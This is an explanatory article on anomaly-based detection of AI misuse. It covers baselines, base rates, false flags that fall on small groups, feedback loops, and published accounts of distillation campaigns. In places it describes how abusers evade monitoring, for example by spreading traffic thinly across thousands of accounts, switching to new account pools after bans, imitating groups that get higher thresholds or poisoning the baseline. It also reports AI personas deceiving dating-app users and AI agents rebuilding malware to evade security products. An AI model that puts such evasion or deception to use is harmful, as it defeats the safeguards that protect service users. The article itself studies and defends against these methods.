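# Whose normal counts as the baseline in anomaly-based AI misuse detection

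## How a detector learns what counts as normal

Anomaly-based misuse detection is a way to look for abuse of a computer service without describing the abuse in advance. A program called an anomaly detector uses past activity to build a statistical picture of normal use, called the baseline, and flags accounts, prompts or texts that depart from it. Banks look for stolen cards this way, companies look for intruders on their networks, and a provider of AI models can look for accounts that produce scams or malware. What the detector flags depends heavily on whose activity went into the baseline.

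A hypothetical hospital pharmacist in Kampala uses an AI model in Luganda, mostly to ask about poisons and overdoses. The account sends no requests for days, then two hundred in an afternoon to translate a batch of patient leaflets. Most of the service's customers live in North America and its logs use California time, so the pharmacist's working day appears as the middle of the night. All of this is harmless but rare on that service, though it might be ordinary among hospital staff in East Africa. Whether a detector flags the account depends on which of those populations it treats as normal.

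### From activity to flag

The method comes from computer security. In 1987, Dorothy Denning published a model of intrusion detection in which a program builds profiles of users' behavior from a computer's logs and treats departures from them as signs of a possible break-in. SRI International, a research institute in California, later developed a similar system called NIDES. *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) describes the system's calculations.

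A designer begins by choosing features, the quantities that the detector will measure. On an AI service these might be request volume, timing, location, language and topic. NIDES counted the log entries a user generated over spans from a minute to an hour, and tracked the mix of activity types, the names of the files the user opened, the terminals they logged on from and the processor time they used. A detector will miss abuse that doesn't affect its features, and a harmless trait can count against someone only if a feature measures it or something correlated with it.

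Next comes fitting the baseline, which means summarizing how the features usually behave. NIDES kept frequencies, means and covariances instead of the raw logs, and updated them daily. The detector then gives new activity an anomaly score, a number for how far it departs from the baseline. One of Javitz and Valdes's examples shows how rarity turns into a score. Suppose a user's count of recent log entries has been distributed like this:

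| Recent log entries | Share of past readings |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1% |
| 10–20 | 7% |
| 20–40 | 35% |
| 40–80 | 18% |
| 80–160 | 28% |
| 160–320 | 11% |

For a new reading, NIDES adds the share of the interval it falls in to the shares of all other intervals that are equally rare or rarer. A reading of 30 falls in the most common interval, so the sum is 100%. A reading of 60 gives 18 + 11 + 7 + 1 = 37%, and a reading of 5 gives 1%. NIDES then converts each sum into the deviation, in either direction, that a bell-curve variable would exceed with that probability. The resulting scores are 0 for the reading of 30, about 0.9 for 60 and about 2.6 for 5, on a scale that stops at 4. A reading far above 320 scores high because it has no precedent, but very low activity also scores high, and much higher than fairly heavy use. The score measures only how rare a reading is, and the calculation doesn't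 take harm into account.

To combine the features, NIDES squares their individual scores S and averages them:

T² = (S₁² + S₂² + … + Sₙ²) / n

Javitz and Valdes noted that this average does not explicitly address correlations between features, and suggested that later versions might. The omission would matter for the pharmacist, whose unusual language, location and hours all follow from living in Uganda, because a formula of this kind would count them as three separate oddities.

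The operator then sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags something. NIDES used past scores to match cutoffs to false-alarm rates, and the security officer chose an alert level based partly on security needs and partly on how many false leads there was time to investigate. One suggested setting averaged three false alerts a day.

Finally, a person or an automated system acts on the flag. The action may be a quiet review, a blocked request or a closed account. For a harmless person, these consequences and the work of appealing make up the false-positive burden. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, cautioned that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish that a fraud has taken place, so a high score is a reason to investigate. Microsoft is less consistent in describing its security-monitoring product, Sentinel. It calls activity outside the normal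 range "anomalous and therefore suspicious", but further down the same page it acknowledges that anomalies "don't necessarily indicate malicious or even suspicious behavior". An operator who automates the response in effect treats every flagged anomaly as suspicious.

### Everyone, people like you, or your own past

The simplest choice is a pooled baseline, which uses one baseline and one threshold for all users. It treats whatever is rare across the service as suspicious. The pharmacist would score high from the first day onward, because no amount of harmless use by one account makes Luganda common among millions of customers. A thief who takes over an account and behaves like an average customer would score low.

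A group baseline compares each user with similar users and treats behavior that is rare among them as suspicious. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for credit cards. For each account, the program finds other accounts that have behaved similarly, follows them over time, and flags the account if its behavior strays far from theirs. Microsoft Sentinel instead forms its groups from organizational records. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, it ranks up to twenty peers for each employee using shared memberships, such as security groups and mailing lists, and gives more weight to membership in small groups than in large ones.

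What counts as normal then depends on what "similar" means. The pharmacist's questions about poisons are routine among hospital staff, where the language is unusual, but among Ugandan users it is the questions that are unusual. A company can use its staff directory to find similar users, whereas a public AI service may have little information about its customers beyond what they type and where they connect from. Some people have no close peers on the service.

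The third option is to compare users with their own past, so that a change in behaviour is treated as suspicious. After some weeks the pharmacist's habits would be the norm for that account. Bolton and Hand gave the example of cardholders who use one card for petrol and another for the supermarket. Groceries on the petrol card can trigger an alarm for that customer, though the same purchase would not be unusual on most cards. Finer baselines can also catch abuse that coarser ones miss. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports that, in a simulated company network, a detection pipeline missed thefts of unusually large volumes of data from a single system until it had a separate baseline for each identity, database table and hour. It then caught 29 of 39 such thefts.

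A new account has no past from which to build a personal baseline, and a harmless user who changes jobs or travels can look like someone who has stolen the account. Someone who opens an account to abuse it may behave consistently from the start, so a personal baseline suits stolen accounts much better than accounts that were always abusive. An AI provider has reason to worry about both. Axelsson warned in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that an attacker can also corrupt the baseline by training the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Updating the baseline makes this easier, but a baseline that never updates will flag ordinary changes in behavior. Javitz and Valdes recommended halving the weight of old behavior every 30 days, so that after 90 days it would count for an eighth of its original weight.

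Operators can combine the three baselines. Microsoft's documentation from about 2024 lists separate tests for whether the country a user connects from is new for the user, new for the organization, or uncommon for the user, the user's peers or the organization. Most of these tests use the previous 90 days of activity. A connection from Kampala could be normal for the user and the user's peers but unusual for the organization. Whether it is flagged would then depend on how the operator combines the tests. An analyst who requires a country to be both new for the user and uncommon among peers will flag fewer people than one who accepts either.

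### Abuse that nobody has seen before

In older security writing, "misuse detection" usually means matching activity against known attack patterns, as opposed to anomaly detection, and *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* still makes this distinction. Axelsson called pattern matching "signature detection", which is a clearer name. In discussions of AI services, however, "misuse" has its ordinary meaning of putting a model to harmful use, and an operator may look for it by either method.

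A supervised classifier also depends on known abuse, but it learns the patterns from examples that people or other systems have labeled harmful or harmless. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million labeled excerpts of AI agents at work in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. It uses a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text, to detect cyberattacks in progress. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces, it caught 93.1% of harmful test excerpts, compared with 72.7% for a second language model reading the text.

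A classifier trained on good labels can detect harm directly, which an anomaly detector cannot do, but it depends on those labels. Bolton and Hand pointed out that supervised methods need examples of both fraudulent and legitimate cases, need confidence that the labels are right, and can only detect types of fraud that have already occurred. Undiscovered fraud is labeled "legitimate" in the training data. Signature-based detectors have a similar limit. Axelsson reported that they did sharply worse on attacks new to them in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defense research agency. Operators want anomaly detectors because these can flag a new kind of scam without a label, provided it looks unusual.

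That proviso matters because new abuse can look ordinary. Canale's complete pipeline, which combined behavior baselines with hand-tuned rules and a language model, found 61% of attacks in the main simulations but only 17% of attack types held back during tuning. Because the methods were combined, the result doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the anomaly detector, but it gives little reason to think that adding baselines is enough to catch new kinds of abuse.

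The question of whose normal counts also applies to supervised classifiers. They learn what is normal from the harmless examples in their training data, and if those examples contain hardly any Luganda, the classifier has had little chance to learn what harmless Luganda looks like.

### Why most flags can be false

Three quantities describe how well any of these systems performs. The detection rate is the share of harmful people or items that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people or items that are harmful, the figure that matters to a reviewer looking at a flagged account.

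A false-alarm rate needs a unit. Javitz and Valdes distinguished the share of a normal user's log entries that exceed the threshold from the chance that a normal user exceeds it at some point in a day. Even at a rate of 0.1% per entry, a normal user with 1,000 entries a day would average one false flag daily.

The NIDES researchers had no stock of real intrusions, so they tested detection by running one user's normal activity through another user's profile, as though the first had broken into the second's account, and counting how often NIDES flagged it. This is a sensible test for stolen accounts. But it counts flagging a harmless person for departing from someone else's normal as a successful detection, and under a pooled baseline that would be a false positive.

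Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000,000 accounts are abusive, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless accounts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All accounts | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 flagged accounts, 90 belong to abusers and the rest to harmless people, so precision is about 0.9%. Catching all 100 abusers would raise precision only to about 1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%.

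Axelsson applied the base-rate fallacy to intrusion detection. The fallacy is to ignore how common a harmful event is when judging what an alarm means. Axelsson imagined a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the system catches both, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 adds roughly one false alarm a day, so two alarms in three are real. At 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and precision falls to around 2%. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms by then. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false positive rates at least ten times higher than the scenario allowed. Those results are old and cover few systems, and Axelsson conceded that a detector may get more than one chance to catch an intruder who stays for a while. The arithmetic still holds, however, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep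 Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field was still unclear about what counts as a low false alarm rate.

The same is true of supervised classifiers. At its 5% false-positive limit, the cyber-misuse classifier that Alfano and colleagues built would flag 50,000 of a million harmless traces.

Pooling evidence helps. In Canale's simulation, detectors that raised an alarm on any single signal found many attacks only if they were allowed hundreds or thousands of false positives a day. Adding up weak signals about the same person, and about the devices and services linked to that person, found most of the attacks with no more than ten. However, the simulated staff were much more alike than the people in real datasets, which should make normal behavior easier to learn. When Canale made them more varied, the ranking of the methods stayed the same. On real logs that lacked the simulation's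 detailed identity records, the same methods found almost nothing within the limit of ten false positives a day.

A false positive rate is also an average over all harmless accounts. Suppose that 20,000 of the harmless accounts in the example belong to people with habits as rare as the pharmacist's, and that the detector flags 10% of them, or 2,000. If it flagged 0.8% of the other 979,900 harmless accounts, the overall rate would still be about 1%, but 2% of the harmless users would receive about a fifth of the false flags.

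## Why outlier detectors flag small groups more often

A small difference in typical scores can produce a large difference in false flags. Suppose a service has 900,000 harmless users in group A and 100,000 in group B. Group A's anomaly scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Group B's scores follow the same curve shifted up by 1, because A supplied most of the activity in the baseline and B's habits differ somewhat from A's. The curves still overlap heavily, with about one in six members of A scoring above the average member of B.

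The operator chooses a pooled threshold t that flags the top 1% of all these users. It has to satisfy

0.9 × P(Z > t) + 0.1 × P(Z > t − 1) = 0.01

where Z is a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and deviation 1. The solution is about 2.59. This threshold flags about 0.5% of A and 5.6% of B, or roughly 4,400 people from A and 5,600 from B. A tenth of the users receive 56% of the false flags.

B's false positive rate is nearly twelve times A's because the threshold lies in the tail of the curve, which falls away more and more steeply. Stricter thresholds widen the ratio. If the operator flags only the top 0.1%, the threshold rises to about 3.44. Most of the people in B whom the looser threshold flagged are then no longer flagged, and fewer than 750 remain, but B receives 74% of the false flags.

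*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) derives a similar effect for a different kind of system, which screens people against many attributes and raises an alert when enough match. When one group has two to four times the exposure of another, it can receive more than twenty times as many false alerts near the threshold. The disparity also changes as data accumulates. With exposure rates of 2% and 0.5%, the system becomes unreliable at 350 attributes for the more exposed group and at 1,400 for the other.

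### What separate thresholds cost

With a group baseline, the operator flags the top 1% of each group, so the thresholds are 2.33 for A and 3.33 for B. The total number of false flags stays at about 10,000, but 9,000 are now in A and 1,000 in B. This shifts false flags from B to A and doubles A's false positive rate.

It may also weaken detection, depending on how abusers score. Abusers in both groups might score around 4, with the same spread as everyone else. Or B's abusers might score around 5, as far above B's harmless members as A's abusers are above A's harmless members.

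| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless users flagged, pooled threshold | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| Harmless users flagged, group thresholds | 1% | 1% |
| Abusers caught if all score around 4, pooled threshold | 92% | 92% |
| Abusers caught if all score around 4, group thresholds | 95% | 75% |
| Abusers caught if B's score around 5, pooled threshold | 92% | 99% |
| Abusers caught if B's score around 5, group thresholds | 95% | 95% |

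How much misuse a group baseline misses therefore depends on whether misuse looks the same in absolute terms or relative to the group. A scam run in Luganda from Kampala would probably share the pharmacist's unusual language and hours, and have other unusual features as well. It would score higher than the same scam run in English from California, so a higher threshold for Ugandan users would miss few additional scams. Request volume could have the opposite effect. If B consists of translators who all send many requests, a spammer who needs a fixed number of messages stands out less among them, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the translators will miss more spammers.

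Even in the unfavorable case, the service catches 93% of abusers overall, up from 92%, as long as they are spread across the groups in proportion to group size. But an abuser who learns that B has the higher threshold might imitate B, perhaps by changing a language setting or routing traffic through another country. If every abuser did this successfully, the detector would miss a quarter of them instead of 8%.

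Group thresholds also require the operator to know who belongs to which group. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, pointed out that this information is often missing, and that each further characteristic multiplies the number of thresholds while leaving fewer examples to estimate each one from. Group thresholds can also raise legal problems. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021), in *FAIROD*, considered flagging equal fractions of each group but rejected it because the decision about a person would then depend explicitly on a protected characteristic such as race or sex, which they noted is unlawful in many settings, including employment.

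### Where the higher scores come from

The worked example assumes that B's scores are higher. In a real detector, the scores depend on how the detector builds its baseline. Many recent anomaly detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each example into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Training minimizes the total error over all examples, and learning common patterns reduces that total much more than learning the patterns of a small group. The network then rebuilds the small group's examples badly, so they get high scores.

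Shekhar and colleagues simulated this by varying the relative size of two groups. As the imbalance grew, the smaller group's scores rose and the detector flagged it comparatively more often. They also ran an ordinary autoencoder on public datasets, making one group four times as large as the other and fixing the true outliers at 5% of each, so both groups deserved flags equally often. In a set of about 4,000 tweets, where the outliers were abusive tweets, the autoencoder flagged 3.7% of those in mainstream English and 10.2% of those that a dialect model had classed as African American English. Withholding the dialect labels from the autoencoder did not prevent this gap, because a tweet's wording carries much of the same information.

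Another of their datasets, which contains possible web advertisements, works as a control. Advertisements have no demographic groups, so the researchers assigned them to groups at random. The autoencoder flagged 2.9% of the larger group and 3.2% of the smaller. A group's small size alone evidently doesn't lead to many extra flags. Its members must also share something that sets them apart from the majority.

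Other detectors, such as local outlier factor, measure rarity by comparing the density of the data around an example with the density around its nearest neighbors. An example in a much sparser spot than its neighbors gets a high score. In *Fair Outlier Detection*, Deepak P and Abraham (2020) worked through a dataset of 75% men and 25% women in which the distance measure rates people of the same sex as more alike. A man's nearest neighbors are mostly men, who are close to him, while a woman's include more men, who are further from her. Her surroundings therefore look sparser, and her score rises even if she is no more unusual than he is.

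They also described how LOF can flag a small group too rarely. A designer may adjust the distance measure so that men and women mix well, without considering a much smaller gender minority. The minority can end up in a tight cluster at the edge of the data, where every member has close neighbors, so LOF misses even the real outliers among them.

*Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) tests which conditions produce which result by starting with unbiased simulated data and altering it in controlled ways. The data had two groups, A and B, of 1,000 members each, and 5% or 10% of each group were true outliers. Five features reflected group membership, five revealed the outliers, and five were irrelevant. The researchers altered group B and then tested an autoencoder, LOF, isolation forest and FairOD, a modified autoencoder that Shekhar and colleagues designed to treat groups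 alike. Isolation forest cuts the data at random and gives high scores to examples that a few cuts can separate from the rest.

| Change to group B | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Remove up to 80% of its members at random | Isolation forest and the autoencoder flag more of B's harmless members; LOF flags B less; FairOD stays even |
| Remove only its true outliers | All four detectors become less precise in B |
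| Make its measurements noisier | All four flag more harmless members of B when outliers are scattered; little effect when outliers form a cluster |
| Give some members A's label and some of A's features, breaking B into fragments | LOF, the autoencoder and FairOD flag more harmless members of B; isolation forest is affected only slightly |

LOF is the exception to the rule that small groups draw more flags. It compares each person with their nearest neighbors, so when B is sparse, its outliers are harder to tell from its ordinary members, whose surroundings are sparse too. Isolation forest compares everyone with the whole dataset, so people in sparse regions take fewer cuts to separate and get higher anomaly scores. An operator who switches from one to the other could reverse the disparity without changing the data.

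Ding and colleagues also tested adding a constant to B's scores on the features that revealed outliers. This shift is similar to the one in the worked example, but it had no effect as long as the groups were far apart on the features that reflected membership. Both groups were large in this test, and the detectors could treat B as a second kind of normal. A pooled baseline can therefore contain more than one normal if each has enough data and the detector is flexible enough to represent it. The single bell-curve score in the worked example describes a cruder detector, or one with too little data on B.

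Ding and colleagues concluded that cleaning up biased data would not solve the problem, because natural differences between groups have the same effects as the biases they added to the data. A group may be more varied, or consist of many small communities that share a census label. They cited a 2011 dispute over attempts by Google and Facebook to block users with uncommon names, which risked excluding people with African first names. Such names are rare in the baseline even when they are recorded correctly. The results come from simulations with fifteen features, so they indicate the possible direction of a disparity but not its size on a real service.

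### Equal numbers do not guarantee equal treatment

An operator could try to balance the baseline by collecting more data from small groups. Meissen and colleagues tested this on medical images, where an anomaly detector learns from healthy patients and flags possible disease. Using three large collections of chest X-rays, they trained autoencoders on sets that ranged from 0% to 100% of one sex, age group or race, keeping the total number of images constant. They used balanced test sets and ran each experiment ten times, training 1,560 models in all.

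Their measure combined the detection rate across all patients with the false positive rate in one group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and higher is better. A group's result improved almost linearly as its share of the training images grew, with correlations of 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. The trend was regular enough that the researchers could predict results for any mixture from those at the two extremes. When a group's share shrank, its anomaly scores and false positive rate rose, which is consistent with the explanation of autoencoders above.

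With equal numbers of men and women, however, gaps remained. In one collection the score was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women, and in another it was 0.73 for young patients and 0.63 for old patients. Black and white patients showed no significant gap under balanced training. The gap between the sexes was smallest with 70% women in one collection, 80% in another and 100% in the third. Increasing a group's share of the training images from none to all raised its score by about 0.09 for women and 0.05 for men, which helps explain why changing the mixture alone could not close a gap of 0.11.

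Meissen and colleagues suggested that some groups are harder for these models to learn, but did not establish why. They said the gaps might also come from errors in the diagnostic labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Disadvantages also compounded in a training set that reflected one hospital's own patients, where the gap between men and women was 0.085 among the old and 0.042 among the young. An audit that checked sex and age separately would have understated the problem for old women. X-rays are very different from account logs, but the study isolates the effect of training share more cleanly than any comparable study of AI misuse, and it gives a reason to measure each group's false positive rate even after balancing the data.

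### Training a detector to treat groups alike

FairOD builds equal treatment into training. The anomaly score remains the autoencoder's reconstruction error, but the network now minimizes a sum of three terms:

L = α · L(reconstruction) + (1 − α) · L(parity) + γ · L(ranking)

The parity term is the absolute correlation between anomaly scores and group membership, so minimizing it pushes the groups' flag rates together. This term alone would allow a useless detector that flags people at random, because it would also flag equal shares of each group. The ranking term prevents this by penalizing the network for departing from an ordinary autoencoder's ranking of each group's members, especially near the top. The constants α and γ set the balance between the terms. FairOD needs group labels during training but not when it scores a new person, so it avoids the legal objection to separate thresholds.

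On the tweets, FairOD changed the two groups' flag rates from 3.7% and 10.2% to 4.9% and 5.3%. On one simulated dataset, it equalized rates that had been 2.6% and 12.8%. It did not narrow the gap on a set of Taiwanese credit-card records. There, the ordinary autoencoder flagged 4.5% of customers over 25 and 6.4% of those aged 25 or under, and FairOD flagged 4.7% and 6.6%.

Shekhar and colleagues reported that the change hardly reduced accuracy. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen outlier scores above a randomly chosen normal example, which is 50% for guessing. On the tweets, AUC was 57% and 55% for the two groups before the change and 57% for both after it. Accuracy didn't fall for either group, but it had little room to fall, since the original detector was only slightly better than guessing at finding abuse.

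FairOD did worse in later tests. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that FairOD's AUC was about 50% on all four of the paper's datasets. On images of handwritten digits from two sources, FairOD found 12% of the anomalies, while a detector that ignored fairness found 65% but with a gap of 41 percentage points between the groups. The paper promotes a rival method, FairAD, which gives the smaller group's errors more weight and trains the network to represent the two groups similarly. FairAD found 67% of the digit anomalies with a gap of about 4 points, but only 34% of the anomalies in criminal-justice records, where its AUC was 62%.

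FairAD's small gap between groups is a gap in detection rates, which don't measure how often harmless examples are flagged. In a breakdown of its flags on the digit images, 179 false flags fell on the larger collection and 144 on the smaller, which was less than a quarter of the size. The false positive rate was therefore more than three times as high in the smaller group. A misuse detector could likewise catch abusers equally well in every group and still wrongly lock people in smaller groups out of their accounts more often.

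FairOD's goal of equal flag rates is also open to dispute. Deepak P and Abraham defended it even where one group might commit more offenses, arguing that people do not choose their sex or ethnicity and should share the inconvenience of suspicion proportionally. Akoglu helped design FairOD, but in a later paper with Ding and Xi accepted that different flag rates may be appropriate when there is evidence that rates of wrongdoing differ. Equal false positive rates are easier to defend for misuse detection because they protect harmless people without requiring the operator to make assumptions about how common abuse is in each group.

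Xiao, Tang and Fan (2025) showed in *Fairness-aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection* that a detector trained purely on normal data can guarantee equal false positive rates across groups without further assumptions, but not the other usual fairness standards. Equal detection rates and equal flag rates across all users depend on how abusers in each group score, and the training data contains no abusers.

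Their method, fair projection, is designed to meet that standard. A neural network maps each group's normal examples onto the same target, a compact cloud of points around zero. A second network recovers the original data from the mapped points, so the first cannot simply discard information. Training reduces the recovery error and the distance between each group's mapped points and the target. A new example's anomaly score is its distance from zero after mapping. If the mapping succeeds, harmless members of every group have the same distribution of scores, so one threshold flags the same share of each group.

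Xiao and colleagues reported the average gap in flag rates over all possible thresholds. In a test on US census data, they treated high incomes as the anomalies and trained on four times as many men as women. A standard detector had a gap of 19 percentage points among normal examples and an AUC of 61%. Fair projection cut the gap to 2 points and raised AUC to 69%. On photographs of faces, with balanced training data, it cut the gap from 10 points to 2 but lowered AUC from 63% to 58%. Removing the explicit fairness term from one variant made it more accurate and less fair, so there was still a trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

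Even when the average gap between groups is small, the gap at the threshold an operator uses can be larger. On the criminal-justice records, with the threshold at the 90th percentile of training scores, fair projection flagged normal examples from one racial group at about two thirds of the other's rate, though results varied widely between runs.

Xiao and colleagues had to make assumptions to extend equal treatment from harmless people to abusers. One is that a scoring rule learned from normal data alone will rank anomalies above normal examples. They based this on machinery, where a valve clogs or a bearing deforms gradually, but abusers, unlike machine parts, have a reason to hide. Another is that the gap between groups among unseen anomalies is at most a small multiple of the gap among normal examples. The worked example shows how that assumption can fail. Once each group has its own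 threshold, harmless members of A and B have identical false positive rates, but if all abusers score around 4, the detector catches 95% of them in A and 75% in B. A projection that lowered every B score by 1 would produce the same loss. With many features, a projection might do better by discounting B's language and hours while keeping the signs of abuse, but only if those signs can be separated from the group's ordinary habits.

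### When flags become training labels

Operators often use an anomaly detector to find cases for review, then train a supervised classifier on the results. Shekhar and colleagues warned that this can turn skewed flags into a lasting bias. Suppose the service in the worked example also has 1,000 abusers, 900 in A and 100 in B, so abuse is equally common in both groups. The pooled threshold catches 92% of the abusers in each group. If reviewers make no mistakes, the confirmed cases reflect the true rates. But suppose they wrongly confirm 5% of the false flags.

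| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers flagged and confirmed | 829 | 92 |
| Harmless users flagged | 4,400 | 5,600 |
| Harmless users wrongly confirmed | 220 | 280 |
| Total labeled harmful | 1,049 | 372 |
| Share of the group labeled harmful | 0.12% | 0.37% |

B now appears three times as abusive as A. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to treat B's language or working hours as evidence of harm, and if its flags supply the next round of labels, the error can grow. Even if reviewers judged every flagged case correctly, the flagged cases would not be a fair sample, so an operator couldn't infer a group's true rate of abuse from them. Shekhar and colleagues proved that if a detector beats random selection and flags equal shares of each group, then abuse must be more common among the flagged members of at least one group than in that group as a whole.

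Reviewers may also never learn that they were wrong. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) examines this problem in fraud detection with supervised classifiers. A transaction that passes eventually turns out to be fraudulent or legitimate, but a blocked one has no later history to check. In the paper's experiment, models were retrained at monthly steps, with some incorrect labels entering after the first. It concludes that operators must deal with the labeling problem to keep a fair system fair. Closed AI accounts pose the same difficulty, since banned users can show they were harmless only by appealing.

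*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) is the best-known mathematical treatment of this feedback loop. It models a system that sends officers to the areas with the most recorded crime. Officers record more crime where they patrol, so the system keeps sending them back regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes reported by the public weaken the loop but do not remove it. Ensign et al. were able to stop it by changing only the data they fed into the system.

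The loop is not inevitable. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used crime data from Baltimore, found that bias did not grow at a constant rate and depended on shifts in where crime was discovered and reported. Disparities between neighborhoods grew in most scenarios, while racial disparities grew in fewer. PredPol, a widely used model, was generally fairer on average than the alternatives, but its bias grew faster on most measures. The choice of model therefore affects the speed of the loop, but these results don't predict how fast it would run on an AI service, because the systems studied forecast crime by place and do not score individual users.

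An anomaly detector can create a feedback loop even without labels. Suppose the operator closes every flagged account and refits the baseline on the rest. In the worked example, the pooled threshold would remove 5.6% of B's harmless members in the first round and 0.5% of A's. B would then make up a smaller part of the baseline, which for an autoencoder would tend to raise B's scores again. Restoring wrongly closed accounts or keeping their past activity in the baseline would slow this. For the labels, the operator needs some cases chosen independently of the detector, which a random check sample provides.

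## How AI companies look for abnormal accounts

AI companies publish little about how they decide which accounts look abnormal. One of the fuller descriptions is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic said these labs distilled Claude covertly, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

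### Accounts that act alike

Anthropic wrote that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts were "distinct from normal usage patterns". An anomaly detector makes this comparison, but Anthropic did not explain how it measured normal usage, or whether it compared the accounts with all customers, similar customers or their own past activity. The tools it listed include classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" systems that search traffic for patterns of distillation, and tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts.

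The table lists the signals that Anthropic published. The last column is inference, because Anthropic did not describe any false positives from these tools.

| Signal | What Anthropic observed | Harmless users who might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt structures | Variations of one prompt, tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of accounts | A class with one assignment; staff who share a template |
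| Narrow focus | Traffic concentrated on a few abilities, such as coding or grading answers against a rubric | Teachers marking essays; a firm that uses Claude for one task |
| Synchronized timing | DeepSeek's accounts working in step, as if sharing a load | Students in the same lesson; businesses running scheduled jobs |
| Shared payment methods | Common payment details across DeepSeek's accounts | A family, charity or small employer paying for several accounts |
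| Linked network addresses and proxies | Related internet addresses; services that resell access to Claude | Offices, campuses and mobile networks that put many people behind one address; people who use a VPN for privacy |

Suppose that twenty of the pharmacist's colleagues in Kampala each open an account, translate leaflets with the same template during the same shift, connect through the hospital's network and pay with the hospital's card. They would match every row of the table. The outlier detectors in the experiments flagged harmless people for being unlike everyone else, whereas the hospital staff would be flagged for being unlike most customers and very similar to each other.

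Anthropic's example was a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which may look harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times. No class or hospital ward produces that much traffic, so a tool that flags only traffic on that scale would rarely mistake either for abuse. But Anthropic has not published its thresholds, and abusers have a reason to stay below them.

Later figures suggest that some do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributes the largest to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. Moonshot spread its traffic much more thinly. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports almost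 300,000 requests from 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. A limit on each account's volume could flag the pharmacist, who sent two hundred requests in an afternoon, and miss Moonshot. To catch Moonshot, the detector has to look for links between accounts, which is the check most likely to flag the hospital staff.

The fraudulent accounts also carry requests from harmless people. One reseller ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with its other customers' requests. Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and showed them the answers as though its Kimi model had written them. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access in China, so some of a reseller's customers may only want to use Claude there. Those customers break Anthropic's rules, but they aren't harmful the way a scammer is. If nobody detects the reseller,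 its traffic may enter the baseline as normal use.

In February Anthropic also announced stricter verification for education accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. Genuine students, security researchers and founders must also pass these checks.

### What one conversation doesn't show

The best argument for watching accounts is that some abuse can't be seen in any single conversation. In its September report, Anthropic described a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Anthropic judged that nobody could see the deception from inside an exchange. A classifier that read each conversation separately would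 have had little evidence of it.

Other cases show how much harm an attacker can do with an undetected account. A Russian-speaking espionage operator used AI agents to rebuild malware whenever security products detected it, and targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out autonomous attacks. It reported that by September 2026 the same method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. A provider can look for abuse of its own service, including abuse through resellers, but it cannot monitor an open model that an attacker runs on a private computer.

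Monitoring does not always stop abuse. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic also chose the September cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how common abuse is. They are still a good reason for some kind of monitoring, but its effect on harmless customers depends on how many of them the same tools flag, which Anthropic did not report.

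### Clio and the Dungeons & Dragons problem

Anthropic has been more open about Clio, a system that groups conversations by subject. A language model first records features of each conversation, such as its topic, length and language (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Clio then converts each topic description into a list of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and uses k-means, a standard method, to divide the conversations into clusters. A language model then writes a title and summary for each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in many languages, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

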